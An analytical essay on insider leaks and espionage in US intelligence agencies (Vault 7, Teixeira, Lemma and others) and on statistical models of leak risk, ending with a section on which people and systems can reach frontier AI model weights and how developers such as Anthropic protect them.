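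A second audit followed, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017). Its visible recommendations are very basic. The auditors wanted the NSA to identify every device on its network, find every separate enclave connected to it, and work out how to monitor desktop computers that lacked activity monitoring. They also found that the NSA had done fewer random inspections at its entrances and exits since a newer security programme began.

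When the audit was published, eight of its ten recommendations were unresolved, meaning the NSA had not agreed to them or had not proposed steps that satisfied the auditors. This is a worse sign than having no recommendations completed, which is normal for a new audit. The NSA's reasons were redacted, so its side of the dispute is unknown.

### The Vault 7 theft

In spring 2016, during the first NSA audit, a CIA employee stole hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had the tools and called the collection Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. Senator Ron Wyden's office says in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity* that he obtained a redacted excerpt of the report from the Justice Department after it had been used as evidence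 in a court case. A judge later sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes.

The tools were on a software development network that belonged to one specialist centre, where people shared administrator passwords. The network had no effective controls on removable media, and users could access old data indefinitely. The centre had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments, so a programmer who needed one could reach many others. Manning's case had involved the same problem of overly broad access, but among a much larger group of users.

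The network also had no activity monitoring, and its servers kept poor audit records. As a result, the CIA did not know about the theft until WikiLeaks announced it a year later. If the thief had secretly given the tools to a foreign government, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The task force could estimate only that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

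All this happened more than four years after the order on insider threats, and the task force acknowledged that the centre's network met every CIA requirement in force at the time. The CIA had secured its main office network early, but it let individual units run their own "mission systems" and decide how to police them. Its regular reviews of privileged users covered only the main network. The units wanted speed and freedom to build what they needed, and the task force agreed that this was often a valid purpose.

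The final versions of the tools were in a better-protected folder called Gold. WikiLeaks had published older code even though Gold held newer versions that were easier to use, so the task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have Gold. This suggests that an internal barrier can work even when the network around it is poorly secured. But Gold's size may also have protected it, because several terabytes were harder to carry away.

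### Continuous vetting, polygraphs and fewer clearances

Other reforms focused on the people with access. In a 2014 report, the House Intelligence Committee argued that continuous checks on employees and contractors might have prevented Snowden's disclosures. It listed foreign travel, foreign contacts, finances, criminal records and commercial databases as places to look for warning signs. The Federation of American Scientists replied that the committee had not explained how any of these would have exposed Snowden. If he was neither a spy nor after money, such records would have shown nothing unusual.

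The Federation was right about the records on the committee's list, but another kind of automated check might have helped. The NSA would have learned of the CIA's late entry on Snowden if it had received an alert whenever a cleared person's file changed.

By December 2024 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders in continuous vetting, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says*. The agency's director, David Cattler, called this good news because of its scale. But the computer system meant to support the new vetting was behind schedule. The Defense Department had started work on it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019, but repeatedly postponed it. Two members of Congress from opposite parties also worried that people in national security posts weren't undergoing all the required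 checks.

Enrolment measures how many people the system covers, not how many leaks it stops. Vetting is most likely to help with people whose trouble leaves a public record, such as an arrest or a large debt. The main official accounts of Manning, Snowden and Teixeira instead describe warnings from colleagues and supervisors, who saw behaviour at work that a credit database would not record, such as a technician repeatedly reading intelligence.

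Polygraph tests have a similar weakness, because they can only cover what a person has done or is planning at the time. Snowden passed his second counterintelligence polygraph before he moved to Hawaii, and the official record does not show that he had yet decided to leak anything. The CIA routinely polygraphs its employees, and one of them took the Vault 7 tools. Supporters argue that the tests deter dishonest applicants and prompt people to admit things they would otherwise hide.

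Leakers are also so rare that even a good test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 people, ten of whom will leak. If the test catches eight of those ten and wrongly flags one honest person in ten, investigators will have to tell eight leakers from 999 honest people. A more lenient test would flag fewer honest people but miss more leakers.

Cutting the number of clearances can keep people off classified networks entirely, and it lets investigators spend more time on those who are still cleared. But the cuts after 2013 fell mainly on people who had no access anyway. Deeper cuts would reach people whose jobs require access. Agencies would then have to manage with fewer analysts and technicians or give their work to others, who might need wider access.

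### The reviews after Teixeira

In April 2023, the month of Teixeira's arrest, the Defense Department began a 45-day review of how the military handles secret information, according to MeriTalk. The steps that followed included a new office to oversee activity monitoring across the department's networks. This addressed a weakness, because colleagues had noticed Teixeira only by chance.

The Air Force announced its own changes in December. It stressed that clearance levels and need to know are "two fundamentally distinct concepts", which some members of Teixeira's wing had not understood. It said it would clarify who must report worrying behaviour, improve training, make sure that security records follow people who change posts, and enforce need to know for electronic information. Most of these steps depend on staff following rules more carefully. Only the last could have stopped a technician's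 search, and its effect depends on how far the Air Force restricts accounts.

In a third review, the State Department spent 60 days examining its own classified networks after Teixeira's arrest. It found signs that Abraham Lemma, a contractor in its intelligence bureau, was removing secret documents, according to CBS News' *State Dept IT contractor charged with espionage*. FedScoop reported that Lemma was a help desk technician there, which makes him another member of the operations staff with far more access than his duties required.

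Lemma pleaded guilty in November 2026 to conspiring to pass national defence information to Ethiopia, and agreed to a sentence of 10 to almost 22 years. Prosecutors said that from 2021 until his arrest in August 2023, he used his access as an IT administrator to take dozens of documents, some of them Top Secret and compartmented. Ethiopian officials used the information in military operations during a conflict there, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026).

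The review found Lemma, who had been taking documents for about two years, undetected by ordinary monitoring. While under observation, he copied intelligence reports into Word documents and stored some on discs that he took home. Investigators may have let him continue so they could collect evidence, but a support technician could still write Top Secret material to a disc thirteen years after Manning's leak.

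His case also tests whether vetting by public records would work. Lemma was born in Ethiopia, had relatives there and travelled there several times. Foreign travel was on the House committee's list of warning signs, but many loyal employees visit family abroad. His searches were much stronger evidence, because his job gave him no reason to read intelligence about a war in Ethiopia.

### How quickly later leakers were caught

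Harold Martin, a contractor who worked at the NSA and other agencies, took classified material home for about two decades. He was still doing so during Secure the Net, and the FBI arrested him only in August 2016. He pleaded guilty to retaining national defence information and received nine years in prison. Prosecutors did not show that he had passed any of it on. He may have escaped notice for so long partly because no published document prompted investigators to look for him.

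People who leak to the public have been much easier to find. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, printed a report on Russian interference in the US election and sent it to The Intercept. The FBI arrested her in June 2017, less than a month after she printed it. Records showed only six people had printed the report, and one of them had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. Winner was sentenced to 63 months, according to ClearanceJobs (2026).

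Asif Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016 and was cleared to read compartmented intelligence. He pleaded guilty to passing on Top Secret information that appeared on social media in October 2024, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*. The FBI arrested him in November, less than a month after the documents appeared. A fast arrest can stop further leaks and may discourage other leakers, but in both cases it came after the information was public.

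Monitoring seems to have worked better in the case of Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a government contractor in Maryland. ClearanceJobs reports the allegations against him, which no court had tested at the time. He first opened intelligence reports unrelated to his duties on 28 October 2025, and by November he was taking screenshots, printing documents and cutting off their classification markings. His employer detected the activity and the FBI became involved. On 8 January 2026 agents searched his home and car and found a document marked Secret in his lunchbox.

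The episode lasted ten weeks, compared with two years for Lemma. The ClearanceJobs article, by a former CIA officer, concluded that the contractor's insider risk programme had worked. It did work better than the CIA's monitoring in 2016. But the indictment accuses Perez-Lugones of sharing classified material with a reporter during those weeks, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026). If that is true, monitoring shortened the leak but did not prevent it.

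Investigators took longer with Ian Brinksman, a software developer who worked for the CIA through a contractor and was cleared to read compartmented intelligence. The FBI arrested him on 23 October 2026 after a referral from the CIA, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he reached "far outside his own duties" for secrets and gave them to a romantic partner who published a newsletter.

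The evidence against Brinksman shows how good records can help identify a suspected leaker. The FBI says that he opened five classified reports between March and October, and that the newsletter ran at least five articles with matching information. At most six people visited the newsletter's page from the government building in that period. Only Brinksman had both opened all five reports and viewed all five articles, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). In Manning's case, the cable database did not keep adequate records of who opened what. But logging did not stop Brinksman from opening a fifth report outside his work after he had opened four.

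The most common failure in these cases is that people could open intelligence reports their work did not require. Lemma, Perez-Lugones and, if the charges are right, Brinksman all had technical jobs and could open such reports. Agencies had become better at recording searches outside a person's job and, sometimes, at noticing them, but had made much less progress in blocking them.

However, court cases are a biased sample. When a system blocks a technician's search, there is usually no crime to report, so successful restrictions leave little public trace. Court cases also leave out anyone investigators never caught, which makes detection look faster than it is. And some cases lack useful detail. *Active-duty Army sergeant pleads guilty in China-linked intelligence case* (Miller, 2026) reports that the sergeant pleaded guilty in November 2026 to conspiring to pass secrets to recipients linked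 to China, but the plea alone provides little information about how much classified material he could open.

Monitoring has a limit, because the people who run the system are privileged users too and are better placed than anyone to know what it will miss. Nathan Laatsch, for example, was a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, part of the system that the 2011 order had required. The FBI began investigating him in March 2025 after he sent an email offering secrets to a "friendly foreign government", according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. The Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* adds that the FBI acted on a tip and arrested him that May after he left material at an agreed spot. He pleaded guilty in August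 2026 to passing national defence information to a foreign government.

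## How far the number of cleared people explains leaks

When WikiLeaks published the State Department cables, Schneier wrote that the more people know a secret, the more likely it is to become public. This is the usual argument for granting fewer clearances. He also wrote that a secret is only as safe as the least trusted person who knows it. That complicates the argument, because one untrustworthy person may add more risk than a thousand reliable ones.

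### The simplest model

Suppose that N people can reach classified information, that each has the same probability q of leaking in a given year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. The chance that one person does not leak is 1 − q, and the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one leak in the year is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^N

This is close to qN when qN is small. In that range, twice as many people means twice the risk.

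Manning, Snowden and Teixeira each made one mass disclosure in the 14 years from 2010 to 2023. If about 4.3 million people were eligible for access in an average year, that is three leaks in 60 million person-years, so the yearly chance that any one person leaks (q) is about 5 in 100 million. At that rate, a group of 500 people would have about one mass leak every 40,000 years.

Three events are too few to fix a rate precisely. The standard 95% range for a count of three puts the interval between about 14,000 and 195,000 years. The rate also depends on the dates chosen, because the period begins with the first leak and ends with the last. Starting in 2001 would lower the rate by about two-fifths, if no comparable leak came before Manning's. Adding the Vault 7 theft to the original count would raise the rate by a third.

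### Why the average does not fit a small group

Even 14,000 years would reassure anyone in charge of 500 people, but that figure is for an average cleared person. Most cleared people could not have taken such large collections, and more than a million had no access at all.

Suppose that only one cleared person in a hundred, or 43,000 people, had the access and skill for a mass leak. If all three leaks came from this group, each member had about a 5 in a million chance of leaking per year. At that rate, 500 such people would have a leak about every 400 years. The total number of leaks is the same under either estimate, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

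Risk also varies from person to person. Teixeira belonged to a night crew of three, and at the average rate such a crew would produce a mass leak once in almost seven million years. His leak does not by itself show much about the crew's risk, since every leaker belongs to some small group. But by January 2023 his supervisors knew that he had disobeyed two orders to stop reading intelligence, so the average rate was no longer a sensible estimate of that crew's risk.

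The model treats each person's decision as independent, but spies often recruit one another or share a recruiter. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used public sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, a foreign intelligence service recruited 16, and friends or relatives recruited 11.

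Spy recruiters look for people who have access to valuable secrets or could get a job that provides it. Cuban intelligence directed Walter Kendall Myers to seek a job with access to classified information, and he became a State Department analyst. Five hundred people with access to an exceptionally valuable secret would probably face more recruitment attempts than 500 average clearance holders.

The record also omits undetected and non-public cases, as Herbig acknowledges. Myers and his wife spied for Cuba for 30 years before the FBI arrested them, and other spies may never be counted. The share of cases that come to light is unknown, but if it were one in ten, the true rate would be ten times the measured one.

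### Counting more cases and fewer people

A wider set of cases gives a higher rate. Among the 67 offenders in Herbig's latest group, 37 held clearances when they began offending, 26 of them at Top Secret. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people who had deliberately removed Defense Department material without authorisation. All were arrested after November 1985 and had been convicted or had pleaded guilty by the end of 2017.

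The table combines these cases with narrower counts of cleared people. The figures for people in access are ODNI's for October 2019, because no annual count covers the whole period.

| Cases | People who could have offended | Yearly rate per 100 million people | One case among 500 people every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mass disclosures, 2010–2023 | 4.3 million eligible | 5 | 40,000 years |
| 3 mass disclosures, 2010–2023 | 1.25 million in access at Top Secret | 17 | 12,000 years |
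| 37 cleared offenders who began in 1990–2015 (Herbig) | 2.95 million in access | 48 | 4,100 years |
| 26 offenders with Top Secret clearances who began in 1990–2015 (Herbig) | 1.25 million in access at Top Secret | 80 | 2,500 years |
| 83 people who removed Defense Department material, over 32 years (Jaros and colleagues) | 2.95 million in access | 88 | 2,300 years |

These figures are rough. The last row, for example, compares Defense Department cases with people in access across the whole government, which makes the rate too low. The last three rows also include small thefts and failed attempts. Authorities intercepted 19 of the 67 people in Herbig's latest group before they passed anything on.

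The count of cleared people leaves out some offenders. In Herbig's latest group, 29 of the 67 held no clearance when they began. Some passed unclassified information, and others had an accomplice with access. An earlier offender, Randy Jeffries, was a messenger for a company that transcribed congressional testimony. He had no clearance, but in 1985 he took classified pages he was supposed to destroy and offered them to the Soviet Union.

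The number of people with clearances does not seem to be the main cause of spying and related offences. In the 1980s, 50 cleared people began committing such offences, or five a year. From 1990 to 2015, the average was 1.4 a year, a drop of more than two-thirds. The cleared population was about as large in 1983 as in 2019. GAO's estimate for 1993 was about a quarter lower, but that decline is too small to explain the drop in offences.

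Some people who began spying after 1990 may still be undetected, but the known number would have to more than triple to match the 1980s. Herbig describes an influx of young service members who volunteered to spy in that decade, many of them hoping to make money. The Soviet Union, then the main buyer of American secrets, collapsed in 1991.

The type of offence and the way people commit it have changed too, and a count of clearances doesn't reflect either change. According to an essay published by the CIA, leaking was not a leading threat in 2003 but later became one. The essay links changes in how people spy and leak to the internet, mobile devices and social media.

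### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

Similar mathematics has produced much higher rates. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long a large group can keep one secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. His formula for the chance L that a secret has come out after t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

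Here N is the number of people who share the secret, and p is each person's yearly chance of exposing it. The term φ has the same form as the yearly risk in the simplest model, but Grimes treats it as the average number of exposures per year.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out. The three were PRISM, which Snowden disclosed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left African-American men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI. The last column of the table applies each estimate to a group of 500.

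| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person (p) | One exposure among 500 people every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million | 490 years |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million | 480 years |
| FBI forensic work | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 9 years |

Using the lowest value of p, Grimes calculated that a group must have no more than about 2,500 people to keep the risk of exposure below 5% over five years, and no more than 125 to do so over a century.

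Snowden's leak appears in both Grimes's calculation and the simplest model, but their rates differ by a factor of about 80. Grimes divided one leak among the staff of one agency over six years, while the simplest model divides three leaks among everyone with a clearance over 14 years. Across these estimates, the interval for 500 people ranges from nine years to 40,000 years. Most of that range comes from the choice of which cases and which people to count.

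*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) raises several objections to Grimes's method. Grimes used only secrets that had come out, which makes exposure look more likely than it is. He also counted an institution's whole staff, although far fewer people may have known the secret. This lowers p, which Grimes intended because he wanted an estimate that favoured the conspirators. The two errors shift p in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Grimes recognised both problems but thought the true p was probably higher than his estimate.

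Hagen also pointed out that a leak doesn't always expose a secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. Estimates based on the time until exposure therefore understate how often insiders try to reveal secrets.

Hagen's "simple proof" against Grimes is weaker. Hagen argues that the Tuskegee study was unethical from its start in 1932 and so lasted 40 years, not 25, and that this shows thousands of people can keep a secret for decades. The objection to Grimes's start date is sound. But with 6,700 people and Grimes's own estimate of p, his formula gives about a one-in-three chance that a secret will last 40 years, so one such case does not contradict it. A more serious problem for Hagen's argument is that researchers had published findings from the Tuskegee study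 in medical journals, so the secret was not well kept.

The formula also contained an error. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip noted in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that Grimes had applied an equation for constant risk to cases where the number of conspirators changed. In some of his graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced φt with the sum of the yearly risks as the group shrinks. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

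The correction did not address the lack of data. Martin Robbins objected in the same discussion that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when one estimate was more than 50 times as large as the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. Three estimates are enough to show that risk varies greatly, but too few to predict the risk for a particular group.

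All three of Grimes's secrets also involved conduct that insiders had moral reasons to expose. Fewer insiders might have moral objections to a weapon's design, but a foreign government might pay more for it.

### How much each leak takes

The loss from leaks depends on their size as well as their number. A simple estimate of the yearly loss is the number of people (N) times each person's yearly chance of leaking (q) times the amount one leaker takes. That amount depends on how fast the leaker can copy and how long it takes someone to notice, and it can't exceed what the leaker's account can open.

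Two hypothetical agencies have equally trustworthy employees. The first has 1,000 people, each able to open a million files. The second has 10,000 people, each able to open 10,000 files. If leakers take everything they can open, the second agency would have ten times as many leaks but lose a tenth as many files. An agency that cut its staff while giving those who remained wider access could therefore lose more files than before.

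Faster detection reduces the loss only if it comes before the leaker finishes copying. Manning copied most of the State Department cables in under two months, so an alert after a year would have saved none of them. In the cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, most offenders were active for less than two years, which is fairly short for a spy but long enough to copy an archive.

The physical limits on copying have also changed. Jaros and colleagues describe how Brian Regan, arrested in 2001, carried more than 20,000 pages out of his workplace in a gym bag. Harold Martin allegedly took 50 terabytes, partly on paper. Growth in the number of cleared people cannot explain such a large difference in how much two individuals took.

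A weakness of the calculation is that the number of files is a poor measure of harm. For example, a single page listing agents' names might get people killed.

### Whether junior staff are the main danger

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were all in their twenties when they began leaking, and all had junior or support posts. Herbig's data allow a partial test of whether young, low-ranking staff are the main danger, as these cases might suggest.

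| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Under 30 when they began | 38% | 55% | 16% |
| 40 or older when they began | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| In the uniformed military | 50% | 47% | 24% |
| Intercepted before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Active for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Young offenders were a majority only in the 1980s, when most of those in the military came from the lower enlisted ranks. Herbig found that these volunteers usually failed. Since 1990, half of all offenders have been at least 40 when they began. Of the 14 recent military offenders whose rank is known, seven came from the six lowest enlisted grades and seven were senior enlisted personnel, warrant officers or officers.

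The offenders Jaros and colleagues studied were younger, with a median age of 35. Of the 82 whose age was known, 32 were under 30. The study covered only Defense Department material and included many people who had begun offending in the 1980s. Herbig's latest group covers a wider range of offences and people, including a car dealer, a truck driver and a pizza parlour clerk.

Neither study shows whether a junior person is more likely to offend than a senior one, because neither compares offenders with the whole cleared workforce. If 16% of offenders were under 30, that would mean young people offend less than average if they make up a third of the cleared workforce, but more than average if they make up only a tenth.

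Motives are another reason not to treat spies and mass leakers as one group. In Herbig's latest group, 25 people acted only or mainly for money and 24 out of loyalty to another country or cause. Only seven of the 77 recorded attempts to pass on information since 1990 were disclosures to the American public. The data show that junior staff do not dominate recent espionage, but with so few public disclosures, they are much weaker evidence about leaks to the press or online.

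Experienced insiders can do enormous damage with a little information. CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow for nine years. He exposed numerous CIA and FBI sources, most of whom were executed (ClearanceJobs, *Lessons from Aldrich Ames*, 2022). He was 52 when the FBI arrested him in February 1994 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case*, 1994).

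Despite Ames's long service, colleagues had often mentioned him as a suspect, according to Deseret News' *CIA Chief Called Too Lenient in Ames Case* (1994). The Senate committee blamed the delay in arresting him on "gross negligence" in the CIA's operations directorate, according to *Senate Report Blames Woolsey for Inadequate Response* (1994).

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked in counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. Alexander Yuk Ching Ma, a former CIA officer who had spied for China, was 71 when a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2024, according to ClearanceJobs' *2024 Espionage Review* (2025).

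Ana Montes's case shows why an offender's age when the spying began can mislead. According to Herbig, a fellow graduate student recruited her to spy for Cuba, and the two women travelled there for training in March 1985, when Montes was still in her twenties. She later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, and passed information to the Cubans for 17 years. Herbig's table would count her among the young offenders of the 1980s, although she gained much of her access through promotion.

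Herbig calls the falling share of long spying careers heartening. The decline may be real, but part of it comes from the date of the study. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the most successful recent spies may not have been caught. Marta Velazquez, the student who recruited Montes, began working for Cuba in 1983, but her case became public only in 2013.

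Senior officers can be dangerous because they may know which few facts matter most, and junior technicians with broad access because they can copy a whole collection without knowing what is in it. Limits on bulk copying would do little to stop someone like Ames, who could remember a name, and closer supervision of recruits would do little to stop someone like Montes after she was promoted.

### What three known leaks can show

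The Manning, Snowden and Teixeira cases prove that certain failures are possible. An agency that believed its monitoring would catch any large transfer would have to reconsider after a single case like Snowden's. Investigators can also trace how each person got the files and identify controls that would have blocked it.

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira are studied because they leaked, so their cases cannot show how risky their kind of job is. All three had excessive access, but so did a great many people who never leaked. If nine in ten network users could open files outside their duties, most leakers would probably have such access even if it had no effect on anyone's decision to leak, though it would still affect how much they could take.

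The same difficulty applies to warning signs. Jaros and colleagues found that 65 of their 83 offenders had shown at least one of the signs used in a method for assessing threatening behaviour, and that other people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in 32 cases. Almost a quarter had told someone other than a handler or accomplice what they were doing. These figures can help identify points where a colleague might have intervened. But the study had no comparison group of non-offenders, so it cannot show how well such signs distinguish leakers from everyone else.

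A better study would match each known offender with several people who had the same type of job, clearance and length of service at the same time. Researchers could then compare how much each person could access, how often they searched outside their assigned work, and what colleagues had reported about them. The study would still miss undetected leakers, some of whom might be in the comparison group, but it would separate the risk of a job from the risk of unusual behaviour in that job.

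Agencies could test access limits more directly by introducing them at some sites before others. Leaks are too rare to show whether the limits work, but agencies could count attempts to open files unrelated to a person's job, which are much more common. The Air Force, for example, could restrict technicians' JWICS accounts at randomly chosen bases first. It could then compare those bases with the others on how many unrelated reports technicians opened, how many attempts the system blocked, and how long repairs took.

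## Who can reach a frontier model's weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It uses its weights to calculate every answer, so they have to be on the computers that run it, not just in a vault.

### Why the weights have to be where the model runs

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer by layer, to get a score for each possible token. It repeats this for each new token. Some designs use only some of the weights for each token, but different tokens use different weights, so the computer needs ready access to all of them.

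The calculation runs on specialised chips, which hold the weights in their own memory because fetching them from elsewhere would be far too slow. Suppose a model has two trillion weights of one byte each, or two terabytes in total. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, one copy needs at least ten chips. A company that runs 1,000 such groups of chips has 1,000 working copies, plus the stored files it loads them from.

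Encryption can protect weights on a disk or on their way to another site. But a server normally has to decrypt them before it can use them, and methods of calculating directly on encrypted numbers are much too slow for a large model. Confidential computing partly solves this problem. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, which the hardware is meant to close off even to the person running the machine. The weights are still usable inside that area, but fewer people control it.

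### Four kinds of access

"Access to a model" can mean four things. Using the model means sending it text and receiving answers. Running the servers means being able to start, stop, move or repair the machines and their software. Reading the weights means being able to open the files or memory that hold them. Copying the weights out means putting a full set somewhere the company does not control, where it cannot monitor or recall the model.

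Most people with access to a frontier model only use it. A rival can still train its own model on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors in 2026 that third parties had tried to copy its models this way. Distillation produces an imitation but does not give the rival the original weights.

The table lists the access each group's work normally requires. People's actual accounts may allow more, as they did for Manning, Snowden and Teixeira.

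| Group | Use the model | Run the servers | Read the weights | Copy them out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Yes | Sometimes | Some, to train and study models | No |
| Infrastructure engineers | Usually | Yes | Some, to load and move copies | Only to approved sites |
| Cloud-provider administrators | No | Yes | No | No |
| Data-centre technicians | No | Hardware only | No | No |
| Contractors and outside testers | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | No |
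| Customers who host a model themselves | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the developer seals the model | They already hold a copy |

Researchers have the best reason to read weights, since they change them in training and examine them to learn how a model works. But many experiments need only a smaller model or a controlled way to run the large one. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. The speaker expected companies to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

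Infrastructure engineers build the systems that load a model onto thousands of chips. Like Snowden, they are privileged users. Some of their tasks involve the weight files, but others, such as balancing traffic between sites, do not.

Cloud administrators and technicians often work for a company other than the model's developer. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic listed four channels for its main commercial models: its own direct service, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. The list shows how many organisations a developer may have to rely on, though not whose staff run the machines or where the machines are. A data-centre technician doesn't need access to the weights to replace failed parts, much as Teixeira didn't need access to classified intelligence to fix a workstation.

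Anthropic also supplied a version called Claude Gov through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needed at least a Secret clearance, and Anthropic did not monitor what they did with the model. These clearances let them use the model but did not permit them to access its weights.

Other customers host a model on machines in their own buildings. Google sells its Gemini models this way to organisations that must keep data on site, and uses confidential computing to protect the weights there. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The developer then depends on the customer's guards and administrators as well as its own.

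Some accounts that can reach model weights belong to software, which uses them to load models, start training runs and move files. AI agents now do some of this work on employees' behalf. A count of authorised staff would not include the automated accounts or the agents.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published how many people can read their frontier weights, how many more can administer the machines that hold them, or how many copies exist. The companies may know these numbers and have good reason to keep them from attackers. But the NSA had also seemed likely to know how many privileged users it had, and it did not. A company could let an independent auditor check the counts and publish only whether they are complete and whether they are falling.

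### RAND's security levels

Companies and researchers usually measure the protection of weights on a scale from RAND, a US research institute. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company at each level could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals making opportunistic attempts.
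- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: standard operations by leading state hacking organisations.
- Level 5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations.

The report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Stopping one kind of attack does little good if another still works, so the levels describe a company's defences as a whole.

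RAND's main recommendations included reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights and gathering all copies on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems. It also advised companies to set up insider-threat programmes and use confidential computing.

Growing demand has made the advice about copies harder to follow. A company can remove weights from researchers' laptops, but it has to add copies whenever it adds chips to serve more users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) links to a report that put Anthropic's committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion. Not all of that money will go to machines that serve models, but the amount suggests that the weights will have to be in many more places.

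Even so, a company can follow the spirit of the advice while it grows. A thousand servers with identical, locked configurations and no individual logins may be easier to protect than ten research machines that their owners set up differently. So the number of different setups, each with its own administrators and exceptions, may matter more than the number of copies of the weights.

Work since 2024 has added detail to the upper end of the scale. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the report's lead author, proposed a national push to reach the highest level. A first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, turned that level into requirements for data centres that also have to stay productive and take frequent updates. Neither document is evidence that any company has reached that level.

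### What Anthropic has disclosed

Of the three developers, Anthropic has published some of the most specific details on who can reach its weights. Its February risk report listed ten notable controls for models under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protection for models that could substantially help someone do serious harm.

Some of the controls restrict who gets access. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights, which is a form of two-person control. Staff have to log in with hardware keys from devices that Anthropic manages, and people with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Others restrict where the weights can go. Storage systems block attempts to write them outside the company's security perimeter, and the network separates sensitive systems from the rest. A central logging system records activity and flags anomalies.

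Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. Copying the hypothetical two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. A speed limit therefore gives monitors time to notice a large transfer before it finishes. A reply of several paragraphs to a user takes up only a few kilobytes, and 500 million such replies would add up to one copy of the model. Anthropic has not published its limits.

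#### Which insiders the protections cover

Anthropic designed the ASL-3 protections to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, and "unsophisticated insiders". It did not design them to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

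That definition is based on access rather than skill, despite the word "sophisticated", so a researcher with average computer skills and a standing account would count. The House committee's finding that Snowden needed no advanced skills suggests that it is sensible to define the group by access. But this definition also means that Anthropic did not promise to stop the people best placed to take the weights.

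The controls still apply to these people. An engineer who requests access needs a colleague's approval, and the logs record what they do. Anthropic wrote only that defending against such insiders would take security investments beyond what it had so far achieved.

It is less clear whether a data-centre technician who can open a server cabinet but has no account has "access" to the system inside. Anthropic included physical attacks among the six kinds it had planned for, which suggests that by "access" it meant having an account, and that its protections are meant to cover attacks by technicians without one. It would help if the company confirmed this, because the answer determines whether those protections apply to a large workforce at partner organisations.

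#### Changes during 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company said it was doing this because its newest models had become attractive to well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous agents on a large scale, and it was building infrastructure faster than it could secure it.

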